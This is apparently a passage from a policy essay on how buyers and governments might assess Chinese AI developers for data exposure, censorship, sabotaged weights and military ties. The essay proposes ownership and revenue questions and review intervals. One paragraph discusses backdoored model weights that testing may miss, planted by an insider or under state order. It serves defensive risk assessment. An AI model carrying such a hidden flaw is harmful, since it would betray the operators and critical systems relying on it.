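The risk the four developers share is probably largest for data that users send to a hosted service. The Chinese authorities can demand that data from any of them, so where the service runs matters more than who trained the model. If an American company hosts Kimi on its own servers, the conversations need not reach Moonshot. The Homeland Security order goes further than this concern requires, because it also removes other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models, and some of those tools may send nothing to China.

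Developers may still differ in how they use data for their own benefit. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot relayed data to Claude, for example, and Alibaba could use chats alongside shopping records. A buyer who insists on a hosted service has good reason to compare the four companies on these points, though it would learn very little from their shareholdings.

How much a model censors its answers depends on the content rules that all four companies follow and on how its developer trained it. Buyers can test for censorship, and results so far have not matched the rankings of state ties. Asking the exact model a few hundred relevant questions, in the languages customers will use, is a better guide than the maker's name. Political censorship hardly matters for some uses, such as sorting invoices.

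Sabotaged weights are the hardest case, because testing may not find them. The maker's identity should matter here, since somebody inside the company would have to plant the flaw. A company with many foreign customers would lose a great deal if one were discovered, which gives Moonshot a stronger motive to resist than a company that sells mainly to Chinese institutions. But the state could order any of them to do it or recruit one engineer, and shareholder lists don't show the risk of either. No case is publicly known, so the chance may be very small, but the damage in a power grid or a weapons system could be enormous. One rule for all Chinese developers is easiest to defend for systems like these. The House committees recommend removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, which is narrower than a general ban.

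When the concern is money or help reaching the Chinese military, the developer's identity matters most, because the risk depends on what that company does and who profits from it. A general rule would have to assume both. The committees' report treats this as a matter for individual companies, since one of its annexes is headed "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force". Anyone assessing Zhipu should check what the annex documents, because there has been little public evidence of military work by these developers.

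This harm also depends on how a buyer uses the model. A buyer who downloads free weights pays the developer nothing, although the model's popularity may help the developer raise money. Subscribers do pay, and some large companies may also have to pay to use downloaded weights, because the committees report that newer licences make them negotiate separate terms. A subscription to Moonshot's Kimi also benefits Alibaba, which is on the 1260H list, through its stake in the company. These sums are small beside what investors have put into Moonshot.

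### What a company assessment would ask for

An assessment should start with the ownership of the whole group, from any offshore parent down to the subsidiaries that hold licences, employ the researchers and run the servers. It should cover the articles of association and shareholders' agreements as well as ownership percentages, because those documents would set out any veto or board seat. The company should also say who leads its Party organisation and what other job that person has.

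A buyer should ask what share of a developer's revenue comes from public bodies and state-owned firms, with police and military customers listed separately, and whether it holds any licence for classified work. The buyer should also ask whether staff who can change the weights or read foreign users' data need official approval to travel, and who holds their passports.

Questions about data should cover where the servers are, which employees in China can reach them, and which outside companies receive users' conversations. Buyers also need test results for the exact version of the model they will run and a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the weights are public, buyers can run the tests and compute the hash without the developer's help.

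Companies will refuse to answer some of these questions. Chinese law may forbid answers about military work, and a company could also lie. A sensible assessor would respond to a refusal by applying the general rule for Chinese developers, so that a company gains nothing by staying silent. This combines the two approaches, because the assessor starts from the country of origin and adjusts for evidence about the company. Secret contracts could still go undetected, which is one reason to keep the strict rule for the most dangerous systems whatever a company discloses.

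Few small companies could assess each developer themselves. A government body could do it once and publish the results, as CAISI already does with its model tests. Large customers could require developers to answer the assessment questions as a condition of their contracts.

Homeland Security will review its DeepSeek order every year, but that is too slow to track changes in ownership. An assessor who examined DeepSeek in May 2026 would have found no known state investors. On a yearly schedule, the next check would have come only after two funding rounds had brought in at least eight state investors. The 180-day interval in the No Adversarial AI Act is better, with extra checks after a funding round, a stock-market listing, a new blacklisting or a serious accusation. Each new model version also needs its own tests. Zhipu will be due for another assessment soon after January 2027, when the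 city funds that invested in it can first sell their shares. DeepSeek and Moonshot will each be due when they publish a prospectus.
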